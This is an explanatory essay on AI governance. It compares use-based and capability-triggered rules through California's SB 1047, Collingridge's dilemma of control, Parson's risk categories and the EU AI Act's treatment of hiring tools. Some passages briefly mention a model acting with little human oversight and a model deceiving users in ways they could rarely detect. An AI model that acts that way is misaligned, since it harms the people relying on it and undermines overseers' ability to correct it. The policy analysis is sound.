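# Should AI governance regulate deployed uses or anticipated frontier capabilities?

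## What use-based and capability-triggered rules are

AI governance covers the laws, standards and company practices meant to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Each rule has a trigger, the fact that makes it apply. A use-based rule applies because of the purpose or setting in which someone uses an AI system, such as hiring, lending or medical diagnosis. A capability-triggered rule applies because of what a model can do, or what lawmakers presume or forecast it can do, whatever its use.

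Suppose a firm receives four thousand applications for one job and has software rank them. Even old, simple software can do harm here, for example by marking down older applicants, because people's livelihoods depend on the ranking. Now suppose a developer trains a large model and finds, before it has any customers, that the model can break into well-defended computer networks. Rules about hiring, banking or medicine don't apply to the model because nobody has put it to use, but a thief who copied it could do a great deal of damage.

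### Models, systems and the companies behind them

Laws have often blurred the difference between an AI model and the software around it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found about twice as many definitions of an AI system as of an AI model. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (how the calculations using those numbers are arranged). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. ChatGPT is a system, and in early 2023 the model inside it was GPT-3.5. A use is whatever a person or organisation does with the system.

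Where the line between a model and an application falls can decide who is liable. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because components of the application had led the model to produce the material. In Italy, by contrast, the problem lay in the model. The data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data in its training set, then let it return once OpenAI had added disclosures to the service, although the data may well have remained embedded in the model.

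The usual terms for the companies involved come from the European Union's AI Act. In the wording reproduced by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, a provider develops an AI system or general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for something other than personal, non-professional activity. So the company that sells the ranking software is a provider and the employer is a deployer. An employer that builds its own tool can be both, because "putting into service" in the European Commission's *Article 3* includes supplying a system for one's own use for its intended purpose.

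A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as a model whose performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. That threshold moves constantly, and legislatures have more often used quantities they can write into law: revenue, spending or, most often in this debate, training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, compares it to the amount of steel in a vehicle, which distinguishes a truck from a sedan but reveals little about what either can do.

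FLOP is a count of total operations, not operations per second, though the two are easy to confuse. An Apple Macintosh G4 of the 1990s managed on the order of a billion operations a second, so it would have needed roughly three billion years to reach a Californian threshold of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A modern cluster running at 10^20 operations a second would need about twelve days. In the same interview, Midha's questioner, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, mistakenly suggested that the threshold would have covered the G4.

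### What the trigger leaves open

The phrases "regulating models" and "regulating uses" describe only what triggers a law, though people often talk as if they described the whole law. They leave open who bears the duty and whether it applies before or after harm.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, distinguish what triggers a rule from the duties it imposes. They would prefer the trigger to be facts about the company, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, rather than models or uses. But they note that a law triggered by a property of a model could still impose duties on everything risky that the developer does, including how it vets staff.

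Use-based laws can also put duties on companies that don't use the AI system themselves. HB 1709, a bill Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have applied when an AI system made decisions with a material effect on someone's access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar things. This use-based trigger would have created duties for developers and distributors as well as the businesses using the systems, so a company that had only built a general-purpose model could have had to write risk plans about hiring.

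Timing is also a separate choice, because both use-based and capability-triggered rules can apply before or after harm occurs. HB 1709, a use-based bill, would have required impact assessments whether or not anybody had suffered discrimination. A legislature could write a capability-triggered law that only made developers pay after a disaster.

### Measured, presumed and forecast capability

"Anticipated capability" has three meanings, and an argument against one of them may leave the others untouched.

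A capability can be measured with a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites one in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. The harm still has to be anticipated, because the test doesn't show whether anyone will misuse the ability and may not predict how the model performs outside the laboratory.

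A rule can also presume that a model has a capability based on an easily measured proxy. The AI Act uses training compute, and the European Commission explains the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP as a way to capture the most advanced models. A developer can work out whether a model has crossed such a threshold without testing it.

A capability can also be forecast for models that do not exist yet. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it expected its models to cross its own high-risk threshold in biology "in the near future". Google reported that a revised Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the company's critical level for assisting cyberattacks within months. Bommasani and colleagues quote both statements. Both forecasts were based on test results from existing models, which makes them much more reliable than guesses based on the general pace of progress, though still uncertain.

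Each sense needs its own kind of evidence. A measurement needs a sound test, a proxy needs a reliable link to the ability it stands for, and a forecast needs the trend to hold. Training compute is a flawed proxy because newer methods can get more ability out of less compute. Midha's dismissal of fears about AI safety as "largely science fiction" has some force against a forecast but very little against a test that a model has already passed.

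### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill to regulate frontier AI models. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), used training compute and cost as its trigger, regardless of how a model was used. It covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered a new version of such a model if the further training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year.

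The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined narrowly:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be a serious enough crime if a person did them;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

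It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Most of the duties fell on the developer. Before training began, it had to protect the model against theft, build in the ability to shut it down, and adopt a written safety protocol that included tests. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. These pre-release duties also applied before the developer used the model for anything beyond training and evaluation, so they covered internal deployment, a company's own use of its model. The developer would also have needed annual outside audits from 2026 and would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to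 identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

SB 1047 imposed duties that applied before any harm occurred, but its penalties mostly applied afterward. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the most significant late amendment allowed the Attorney General to sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred, whereas earlier drafts had allowed suits over negligent safety practices alone. The final text is slightly less clear, since it lists injunctions without stating that condition, but it reserves the main penalty (up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, and 30 percent for repeat violations) for violations that cause injury, loss or imminent danger.

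The bill used all three senses of anticipated capability. A proxy determined which models it covered, testing affected whether developers could release them, and the case for the law rested largely on a forecast. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, an explainer from the bill's supporters, conceded that "models currently do not possess" the dangerous abilities but might within a couple of years. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", and put the threshold at roughly ten times the compute of any model then available.

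Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that no finding in the machine learning literature singled out models at the 10^26 threshold as especially dangerous. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, defended the threshold as a filter and never really argued that there was such a finding. He wrote that developers had already tested models below it for highly hazardous abilities and that the evidence suggested the models lacked them, so the law could exempt them. This is a decent argument for exempting the small models of 2024, but a much weaker one for exempting those of later years. The Assembly committee acknowledged that a 10^25 model might one day be capable of critical harm, or that 10^26 models might turn out to be harmless.

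Google, Meta, OpenAI and many trade associations opposed the bill. According to the Carnegie Endowment's (2024) summary, they predicted that regulating how companies develop models, instead of the harms people cause by using them, would hamper innovation. The National Venture Capital Association made the same point in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), asking for a focus on specific high-risk applications. The legislature still passed the bill, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

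Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His best-known objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", helped to make critical decisions or handled sensitive data. It would apply stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection supports a use-based trigger. His other main objection was that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, so the bill would give the public a false sense of security. The two objections support different rules, though people usually quote them together. If small models can be dangerous in any setting, the remedy is a better measure of capability rather than a list of high-risk settings.

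The objection about basic functions was also weaker than it sounds. A developer would have carried out the bill's duties for the model as a whole, not for each email it summarised, and a business that only built a product on the model would have had little or nothing new to do. But Newsom was right that the developer's costs would have been the same whether its customers were hospitals or greeting-card companies.

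Senator Scott Wiener replied the same day or soon after in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He said that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the veto left developers with voluntary commitments nobody could enforce. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, called the veto a gamble because catastrophic threats might appear quickly.

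Wiener had given a better answer to the point about high-risk settings in August, when he replied to Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress who had objected that the bill neglected discrimination and deepfakes. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) said that California handles such problems bill by bill, and listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature. One of them, AB 2930, would have made developers and users of automated decision tools assess their impact, which is the kind of use-based regulation Newsom found missing. This division of labour makes sense because impact assessments for deployers in regulated settings would not reach somebody building a pathogen.

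### Where the disagreement lies

Very few people in this debate want only one kind of rule. Newsom told legislators in his veto message that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In 2025 he signed Wiener's next frontier AI bill, SB 53, which Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025) discussed in *Scaling Laws*. Wiener also supported several use-based bills. The AI Act contains both triggers, although the duties for its listed high-risk uses, including hiring, now start only in December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

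Midha comes closest to a purely use-based position, with "zero liability at the model layer" and enforcement against malicious users. In *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024), the Center for AI Policy called for a central regulator whose requirements would rise with a model's capabilities, but it accepted that regulating by use had made sense while AI systems were narrow. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British policy, proposes frontier rules to complement rules on uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who prefer to regulate companies, still see some role for both of the older approaches, use-based and capability-triggered.

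People disagree about which risks each trigger should cover. Unfair hiring fits a use-based rule easily, since the harm depends on the decision and the employer can be held responsible for it. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are harder to place. Midha thinks AI gives attackers speed and scale but does not change the basic methods of attack, so the law should pursue the attackers. Wiener thinks developers must look for the dangerous abilities before release. Deception by the model itself is even harder for a use-based rule to address. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training would have built in the tendency before anyone used the model, and that users could rarely detect it.

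The dispute is partly about when a legislature knows enough to act. Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Wiener replied to Lofgren that a state that waits for standards to become completely clear will never legislate. Both faced what the British scholar David Collingridge called the dilemma of control, in which a technology is easy to change before anyone knows its harms and hard to change afterwards.

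## Collingridge's dilemma: early ignorance and late loss of control

Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Birmingham, set out the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), drawing mostly on nuclear power, pollution and the motor car. He also proposed a way round the dilemma, but people who cite the book tend to leave it out. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that writers on responsible innovation cite him often but engage very little with his arguments.

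### The argument

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reconstructs the argument from Collingridge's early books. It runs roughly like this:

1. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and must be able to change the technology.
2. Early in its life they can change it, but they cannot know enough about its social consequences to justify doing so.
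3. Once the consequences are plain, changing it has become expensive and slow.
4. A technology is always at one of these two stages.

It follows that attempts at control fail, either because people know too little or because they can no longer do much about it.

In the second premise, Collingridge claimed only that people know too little "to warrant controlling" the technology, not that they know nothing about it. How much knowledge is enough depends on how burdensome the control would be, so a duty to report accidents needs less evidence than a ban. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, add that he was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. This vagueness matters when software can reach millions of people within months of its release.

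Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 anyone could have changed its design or the rules for its use fairly easily, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol, the dependence on a non-renewable fuel or the effects on social life. By 1980 people knew about all of these, but the car had become very hard to change.

Some harms of motor traffic were visible in 1908, though. In a House of Lords debate that July, a speaker cited a Royal Commission that had no doubt about the damage and discomfort caused by dust from the roads (Hansard, 1908). The Commission had even listed remedies: altering the cars, treating the roads and regulating speed. This fits Collingridge's account quite well, since the visible harm was small compared with those to come.

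Lead fits Collingridge's dilemma less well. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts how the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson told a conference that lead threatened public health as seriously as infectious disease and would poison people gradually. Americans still adopted leaded petrol as their main fuel in 1925. According to Genus and Stirling, the findings of one dominant expert, Kehoe, then led to an erroneous limit for safe exposure in the 1930s. So somebody knew of the danger early, and the failure lay in whose evidence counted. Collingridge discussed this problem, which he called dogmatism, but it doesn't appear in the famous two-sentence version of the dilemma.

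### What causes entrenchment

Technologies become hard to change mainly because they come to depend on one another. Once people have built roads, filling stations and suburbs around the car, anyone who wants to change the car has to change those as well. *Technological and institutional 'lock-in' as a barrier to sustainable innovation* (Foxon, 2002) reviews a closely related idea from the economist Brian Arthur, who traced lock-in to increasing returns. Each new adopter makes a technology cheaper, more familiar or more useful for the next one, so a rival that might have been better in the long run never catches up.

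Planners can make this worse without meaning to. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in electricity supply, which begins when planners forecast high demand because they fear shortages more than surpluses. They build large power stations to meet the forecast, consumers use more because supply is plentiful, and the growth in demand seems to prove the planners right. Energy efficiency and smaller sources of supply look riskier than they are. Competition between firms or countries can have a similar effect when they all try to get ahead with the same approach instead of looking for alternatives.

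Collingridge also listed signs that a technology would be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. By these signs, a frontier model is much harder to correct than a hiring tool built on it, because the model needs enormous investment in specialised data centres and thousands of products may depend on it. An employer can stop using applicant-ranking software in an afternoon if it still has staff to read the applications.

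### Collingridge's remedy

Most attempts to escape the dilemma rely on better prediction, and Collingridge thought they were hopeless. He followed Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances by finding errors rather than by proving theories true. On this view people should expect their decisions about technology to be wrong, and should choose the ones whose mistakes they can find quickly and put right cheaply. He called such decisions corrigible. (AI safety researchers use the word differently, for a system that accepts correction.)

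In practice, decision-makers have to keep monitoring a decision for signs of error long after they take it. When nobody knows what a mistake will cost to fix, options with low fixed costs are better because less money is lost if they fail. Many small units are better than a few large ones, even if some economies of scale are lost, and having several technologies available is better than relying on one. Collingridge even advised against any decision that people cannot take in small steps. He also wanted the groups with a stake in a decision to share power over it, each with a veto, partly because experts working for large organisations tend to be too optimistic about their own projects.

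Collingridge admitted that flexibility is expensive, and Croy's main objection starts from there. A developer has to decide how much to spend on detecting and correcting errors, and for that it needs some idea of how serious the errors will be. But Collingridge had ruled out such predictions. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Croy adds that some problems, such as finding a treatment for AIDS, are urgent enough to justify a less flexible approach.

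Collingridge's answer was that people can judge how flexible a system is from the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it. This seems right for simple comparisons. A trial in one town is easier to reverse than a national programme, whatever goes wrong. But that doesn't show the trial is worthwhile, and Croy has the stronger argument on this point. Croy concludes more modestly that when knowledge is scarce, some of the options under development should be corrigible. He also rejects the fourth premise. He thinks most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. For example, people could predict the effects of an electric car in 1990 far better than those of a car in 1908.

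Genus and Stirling value the remedy more highly, but they object that Collingridge never explained how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how to give them real influence over decisions when powerful interests oppose it. They add that small steps suit some problems badly, such as climate change, which seems to demand fast, large-scale change. Liebert and Schmidt worry that anyone who took Collingridge's criteria seriously might stop developing new technologies altogether.

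### How the dilemma applies to the two triggers

Use-based and capability-triggered rules seem to face opposite problems in the dilemma. By the time a use-based rule applies, people may already depend on the system. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research on generative AI that found that many risks became apparent only after wide deployment. A capability-triggered rule can apply before a model has any users, when it is still easy to change, but legislators then have less evidence to work from, as they did with SB 1047.

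This is a useful first approximation, but the dilemma is about when to act, while a trigger determines what a rule applies to. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Maas's book on the global governance of AI, uses Collingridge to discuss timing and separately discusses Maas's proposal to focus on AI capabilities.

A legislature can write a use-based rule before anyone has adopted the use, for example by forbidding employers to let software make the final decision on dismissals. The rule would be easy to obey because nobody would depend on the practice yet, but the drafters would have to guess which uses would matter. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) similarly criticises the EU AI Act for relying on categories that assume people can define and contain risk in advance. Drafters of early use-based rules therefore face the same ignorance as drafters of early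 capability-triggered ones.

Capability rules need not rest on guesses, because developers can test their models. But Collingridge's premise was about social consequences, and how well a test predicts those depends on the capability being tested. If a test shows that a model can break into well-defended networks, the harmful use is obvious, though it remains unclear how many people will try it and how well defenders will cope. It is much harder to predict the harm from a test showing that a model is unusually persuasive.

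A capability-triggered rule can also come too late. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies, even if a good test later reveals a danger.

### Parson's six kinds of risk

Parson, an environmental law professor at UCLA, argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) that regulators have failed less often than a strict reading of the dilemma implies. He restates the dilemma as a tension between regulators' need for knowledge of what causes a risk and their need for control, by which he means the legal, technical and political means to do something about it. Looking back over about forty years, mostly at environmental and safety risks, he describes three kinds that industrial democracies have managed fairly well and three that have given them much more trouble.

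Regulation's biggest successes involve new technologies that do harm in familiar ways. If a factory's new process burns fuel or leaves waste, regulators can work out what the emissions will do. As Parson puts it, "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table". Rules still tend to arrive late, after millions of polluting cars are on the road, but they catch up. He concedes that this counts as success only if the environment can tolerate the delay and the damage isn't sudden or irreversible.

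Operators of nuclear plants and civil aircraft can't learn much about serious failures from experience, because these are rare and have complicated causes. Both technologies did well anyway because there are few nuclear plants, aircraft designs are highly standardised, competent organisations run both, engineers can build in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle. Parson points out that even Chernobyl, with roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected from cancer, killed far fewer people than American coal-fired power stations, whose pollution caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone. Collingridge had considered nuclear power the clearest example of his dilemma. The safety record addresses only part of his case, because he also objected to the size, cost and inflexibility of the plants, which make them hard to replace however safe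 they are.

Parson's other possible success is the governance of scientific research that has a tiny or unknowable chance of causing a catastrophe. His examples are early genetic engineering, experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, and particle colliders. Even less was known about these risks, since experts disagreed about whether there was any danger. Control was unusually strong because public agencies funded much of the work and the researchers formed small, close networks. Genetic engineering and the colliders went ahead after expert reviews and nothing terrible happened, though Parson admits this may have been luck.

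Regulators have struggled more when scientists discovered a new way for something to do harm. Nobody knew that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer until the 1970s, and by then industry was using them on a large scale. Smog from car exhausts, acid rain and the build-up of pesticides in animals followed the same pattern. Scientists needed time to settle whether each claim was true, while companies had a financial reason to prolong the argument. Parson concludes that a new mechanism of harm predicts difficulty in regulating better than a new technology does.

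Risks that depend on how people respond to a technology are also hard to manage. He mentions the effects of smartphones on driving and on adolescents, and the fear that cheap climate engineering would weaken the will to cut emissions. General abilities with many uses are especially likely to create such risks. Rules aimed at the technology may be misdirected, because the same technology does good or harm depending on the user, while rules aimed at behaviour have to reach huge numbers of people and may interfere with their liberties. Attempts to limit gun deaths have tried both approaches, and their record is not encouraging.

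His last group consists of capabilities so diffuse and weakly defined that people argue over a name. He includes artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and several others. Each term covers many activities with different risks, and debate about it becomes polarised or turns into a dispute about definitions. Laws based on such a term cover too much or too little, and researchers can avoid them with small changes, as they did with clumsy attempts to ban cloning.

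Regulating AI looks less hopeless once one separates its different risks. Discrimination in hiring is a familiar harm from a new technology, much like pollution from a new factory. Frontier models resemble nuclear power in that a few technically competent companies build them at great expense. But there is far less political agreement about their danger, and a thief can copy a model, unlike a reactor. The effects of chatbots on people's friendships or political opinions are more like those of smartphones.

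For the hard cases, Parson recommends acting with less knowledge than regulators normally require. He would let risk assessors speculate, in a disciplined way, about how people might want to use a new capability. He would also accept some excessive control as a precaution, including early restrictions on research or on particular uses, so long as regulators could loosen or tighten the rules as they learned. His example is the do-it-yourself gene-editing kit, then on sale for about $200. Once thousands of hobbyists have one, a government can do little, so any intervention has to come earlier. He recognises that this approach would shift power from elected bodies towards technical experts.

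### Does the dilemma favour early control?

Adam Thierer, who wrote on technology policy at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at George Mason University, has objected that the dilemma invites early regulation. If people can control a technology only while it is young, the natural conclusion is that governments should step in then, before anyone has shown harm. He regards this as a version of the precautionary principle, under which developers must prove a product safe before they sell it. In *Does permissionless innovation even mean anything* (2017), he argues instead that opponents of a new technology must make a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and that otherwise any problems "can be addressed later".

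The objection is fair against many people who invoke Collingridge, perhaps including Parson, but not against Collingridge himself. He denied that anyone could predict well enough to justify early control, and a developer trying to prove its product safe would need just as much foresight. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that he did not think the dilemma insurmountable and that he favoured governance that adapts to new evidence. Like Thierer, he believed in trial and error, but Thierer expects people to be able to fix problems later, while Collingridge thought they could do so only if they had taken care to keep the technology changeable.

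Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, objects to Thierer's default on political grounds. He argues that it detaches innovation from democratic oversight and puts almost unlimited faith in affected people's ability to adapt. As a result, everyone else has to live with the direction of change that entrepreneurs and investors choose.

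A better argument for Thierer's side is the harm that rules themselves can do. Reason's *The Luddites' Veto* quotes the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who warned in 1988 that making new things more costly to try would leave existing hazards in place. Laws also become entrenched, just as technologies do. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that premature regulation can lock in early designs and protect the large companies that can afford to comply. He cites Bluesky, a small platform that withdrew from Mississippi after the state required social media platforms to verify users' ages. He also argues that agencies then find their own rules too slow and too legally risky to update.

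Dickinson would rely instead on general law, such as the law of fraud, contract and compensation for injury, which courts can apply to any technology. This approach is attractive for harms such as deception by a chatbot, but much weaker where the damage is irreversible or more than the responsible company could pay for. It seems right to judge a proposed rule by Collingridge's own test of how quickly anyone would notice that it was a mistake and how hard it would be to undo.

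### The cost of waiting

A small calculation shows what the choice between acting early and waiting depends on. The figures are invented. Suppose that:

- C is the cost of an early rule;
- p is the chance that the harm is real;
- H is the size of the harm;
- r is the share of it that later action cannot prevent;
- L is the extra cost of late control;
- m is the chance that the early rule misses its target.

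If legislators wait, they lose nothing when the harm turns out to be imaginary. When it is real, they suffer the unpreventable part, rH, and pay L as well, so waiting has an expected cost of p × (rH + L). If they act early they pay C whatever happens, and with probability m the rule fails and leaves them where they would have been anyway. Acting early is therefore cheaper when

C < (1 − m) × p × (rH + L).

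Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a $500 billion harm, and later action could not prevent 60 percent of that harm. Late control costs an extra $100 billion, and the early rule has an even chance of missing. Then rH + L is $400 billion, and the early rule is worthwhile if it costs less than $10 billion. If later action could prevent all the harm, r would be zero and the limit would fall to $2.5 billion. The case for acting early is therefore strongest when the damage can't be undone, but the extra cost of late control still gives some reason to act early when it can.

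The trigger mainly affects m. A compute threshold misses if a small model turns out to be dangerous, and a list of high-risk uses misses if the harm comes from an unlisted use. With the first set of figures, raising m from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the limit from $10 billion to $2 billion. Collingridge's remedy affects the other terms. A technology that stays easy to change keeps r and L low, so waiting costs less, and a rule that is easy to repeal keeps C low.

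Collingridge would have distrusted this calculation because it depends on p. Putting a number on a risk assumes that people can list what might happen and judge how likely it is. He thought that decisions about new technologies are made under ignorance, when people can't make that list. Nobody in 1908 could have given a probability for harm from leaded petrol, because nobody had yet thought of putting lead in petrol for cars. The limit here is proportional to p, so two experts who put p at 0.5 percent and 50 percent would get limits of $1 billion and $100 billion, a gap that only reflects their disagreement about p.

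The calculation is still useful for finding how high p must be to justify early action. For a rule costing $1 billion, with everything else unchanged, early action is worthwhile if p is above 0.5 percent. Legislators may be able to agree that a risk is more likely than that without agreeing on how likely it is. This doesn't help with harms that nobody has imagined, but people have already described several of the disputed AI harms, such as cyberattacks, in some detail.

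Economists approach the same problem through option value. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping a choice open has value when a decision is irreversible and better information is expected. The expected benefits of flooding a wild valley, for example, should therefore exceed the costs by enough to make up for losing that choice. Option value can support either early or delayed regulation, though people sometimes use it to argue for delay. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) describes earlier work that treated both the sunk costs of an environmental rule and the lasting benefits of preventing damage as irreversible. In AI, regulating early risks imposing a bad rule whose compliance costs companies can't recover, while waiting risks the release of a model that can't be recalled.

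Whether early ignorance or late loss of control is the bigger problem depends partly on how fast evidence arrives. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) works through a climate example in which a planner can cut emissions now or wait for better evidence about how sensitive the climate is. Waiting can be best if the evidence comes quickly and the climate changes slowly. If learning is slow and a tipping point may be near, the planner should act early. For AI, it matters whether researchers learn about a model's dangers faster than businesses and governments come to depend on it.

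Waiting doesn't produce knowledge by itself. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies adopting AI, finds that small pilots are valuable only because they change what a company can do when it faces the bigger decision. The closest equivalent for a legislature would be a low-cost requirement to test models and report accidents, passed well before anyone knows whether stricter rules are needed.

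*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh, 2026) offers a way to do without p. In Koh's model, a company learns about a technology's dangers partly by scaling it up, which may be irreversible, and partly by waiting, which delays the benefits. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or what it wants. Koh proves that an adaptive cap on how fast the technology can grow gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. This is close to Collingridge's advice to move in small steps, and it needs no forecast. A regulator would still have to decide what to measure, though, because a cap on training compute would restrain very different things from a cap on the number of hospitals using a model.

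## How use-based AI rules work and where they fail

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which won't apply until December 2027, illustrate how a use-based rule is supposed to work. Suppose a software company (the provider) sells a supermarket chain (the deployer) a tool that ranks job applicants.

### A hiring tool under the AI Act

The procedure starts with the tool's intended purpose. In the current text of the Act, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this means the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider has to settle this before it sells the tool, so its own description of the use triggers the rule before anyone has used the tool.

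The provider then checks that purpose against Annex III, a list of high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a nearly identical tool, which scores candidates and picks out the top five. They classify it as high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it, because recruiters rely mainly on its ranking. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026). The Commission can add uses to Annex III if they are at least as risky as those already listed, but only within the eight areas. Adding a use outside those areas would require new legislation.

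Some listed tools are exempt because they have little influence on the decision. The provider can claim an exemption if its tool only does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves work that a person has already finished;
- looks for patterns or anomalies in past decisions, without replacing the human judgement;
- prepares material for someone else's assessment.

Software that converts CVs into a standard format would probably qualify for the exemption. The ranking tool would not, because it evaluates the applicants. It also profiles them by using personal data to judge things like their likely performance at work, and the Act allows no exemption for profiling. The provider could not get around this by splitting the tool into harmless-looking modules, since the European Commission would assess them together. Providers decide for themselves whether they are exempt,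 but they have to document their reasons and register the tool in an EU database.

The provider must then identify the risks to applicants, both when employers use the tool as intended and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways. It must reduce those risks and test the tool against performance measures chosen beforehand. The training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the tool will be used to assess, and the provider must check the data for bias. The European Union's *Article 16 Obligations of providers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) also requires a quality management system, record-keeping and storage of the tool's logs.

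To do all this, the provider may need past applications from its customers, and it needs to know who will operate the tool and where. To check whether the tool marks down an ethnic minority, it also needs data on applicants' ethnicity, which European law normally restricts. The Act lets providers use such data for this purpose under strict safeguards. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, extended this permission to deployers because their choices can also introduce bias.

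The provider must then show that the tool meets the requirements, a step known as conformity assessment. For a hiring tool, the provider does this from its own documentation, without an outside inspector. It signs a declaration, adds the CE marking found on toys and appliances, and registers the tool. Technical standards are supposed to specify how much testing is enough and how representative the data must be, but they are late.

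The supermarket has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool, keep the logs and tell applicants that it is using the tool. It is also responsible for the quality of the data it feeds in, since the provider may never see the applications. Unlike a public employer, a private supermarket would not have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, a duty covered in *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

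After the sale, the provider must keep collecting and reviewing evidence about how the tool performs, much of it from deployers. It must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, injuries and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so proven discrimination could count. National market surveillance authorities, who may be the first outsiders to see any of the provider's paperwork, can check whether it classified the tool correctly, order it to fix problems and fine it.

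Many tools already on the market will not have to meet these requirements. According to the European Commission, the Act covers older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly, with a separate deadline for those meant for public authorities. This spares companies the cost of reworking old products, but also exempts the tools that employers have had the most time to become dependent on.

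### The case for regulating by use

Wang, Selbst and colleagues argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026) that regulators should generally target how people use AI and the consequences. They start from the difference between task-specific systems, which developers build to predict one thing, and general-purpose systems.

Task-specific systems mostly help people make decisions about other people. An employer, a lender and a landlord may use quite different software, but it raises similar worries about fairness and explanation, so similar rules can cover all three. The uses of a general-purpose model don't share a set of worries in this way. The same model may write children's stories that are unsuitable for children, legal documents that cite invented cases and code that has security holes. A rule for the model as a whole can't account for these differences,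 so regulators have to base it on technical properties such as training compute. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules broad in scope but "shallow in substance".

Regulating by use also makes better use of existing agencies. American regulators applied employment, credit and housing rules to automated decisions for years before ChatGPT. Copyright and biological weapons each have their own laws and experts, and those experts differ in how much risk they will accept. Wang and colleagues worry that a single framework for AI would overlook the people best placed to judge each problem.

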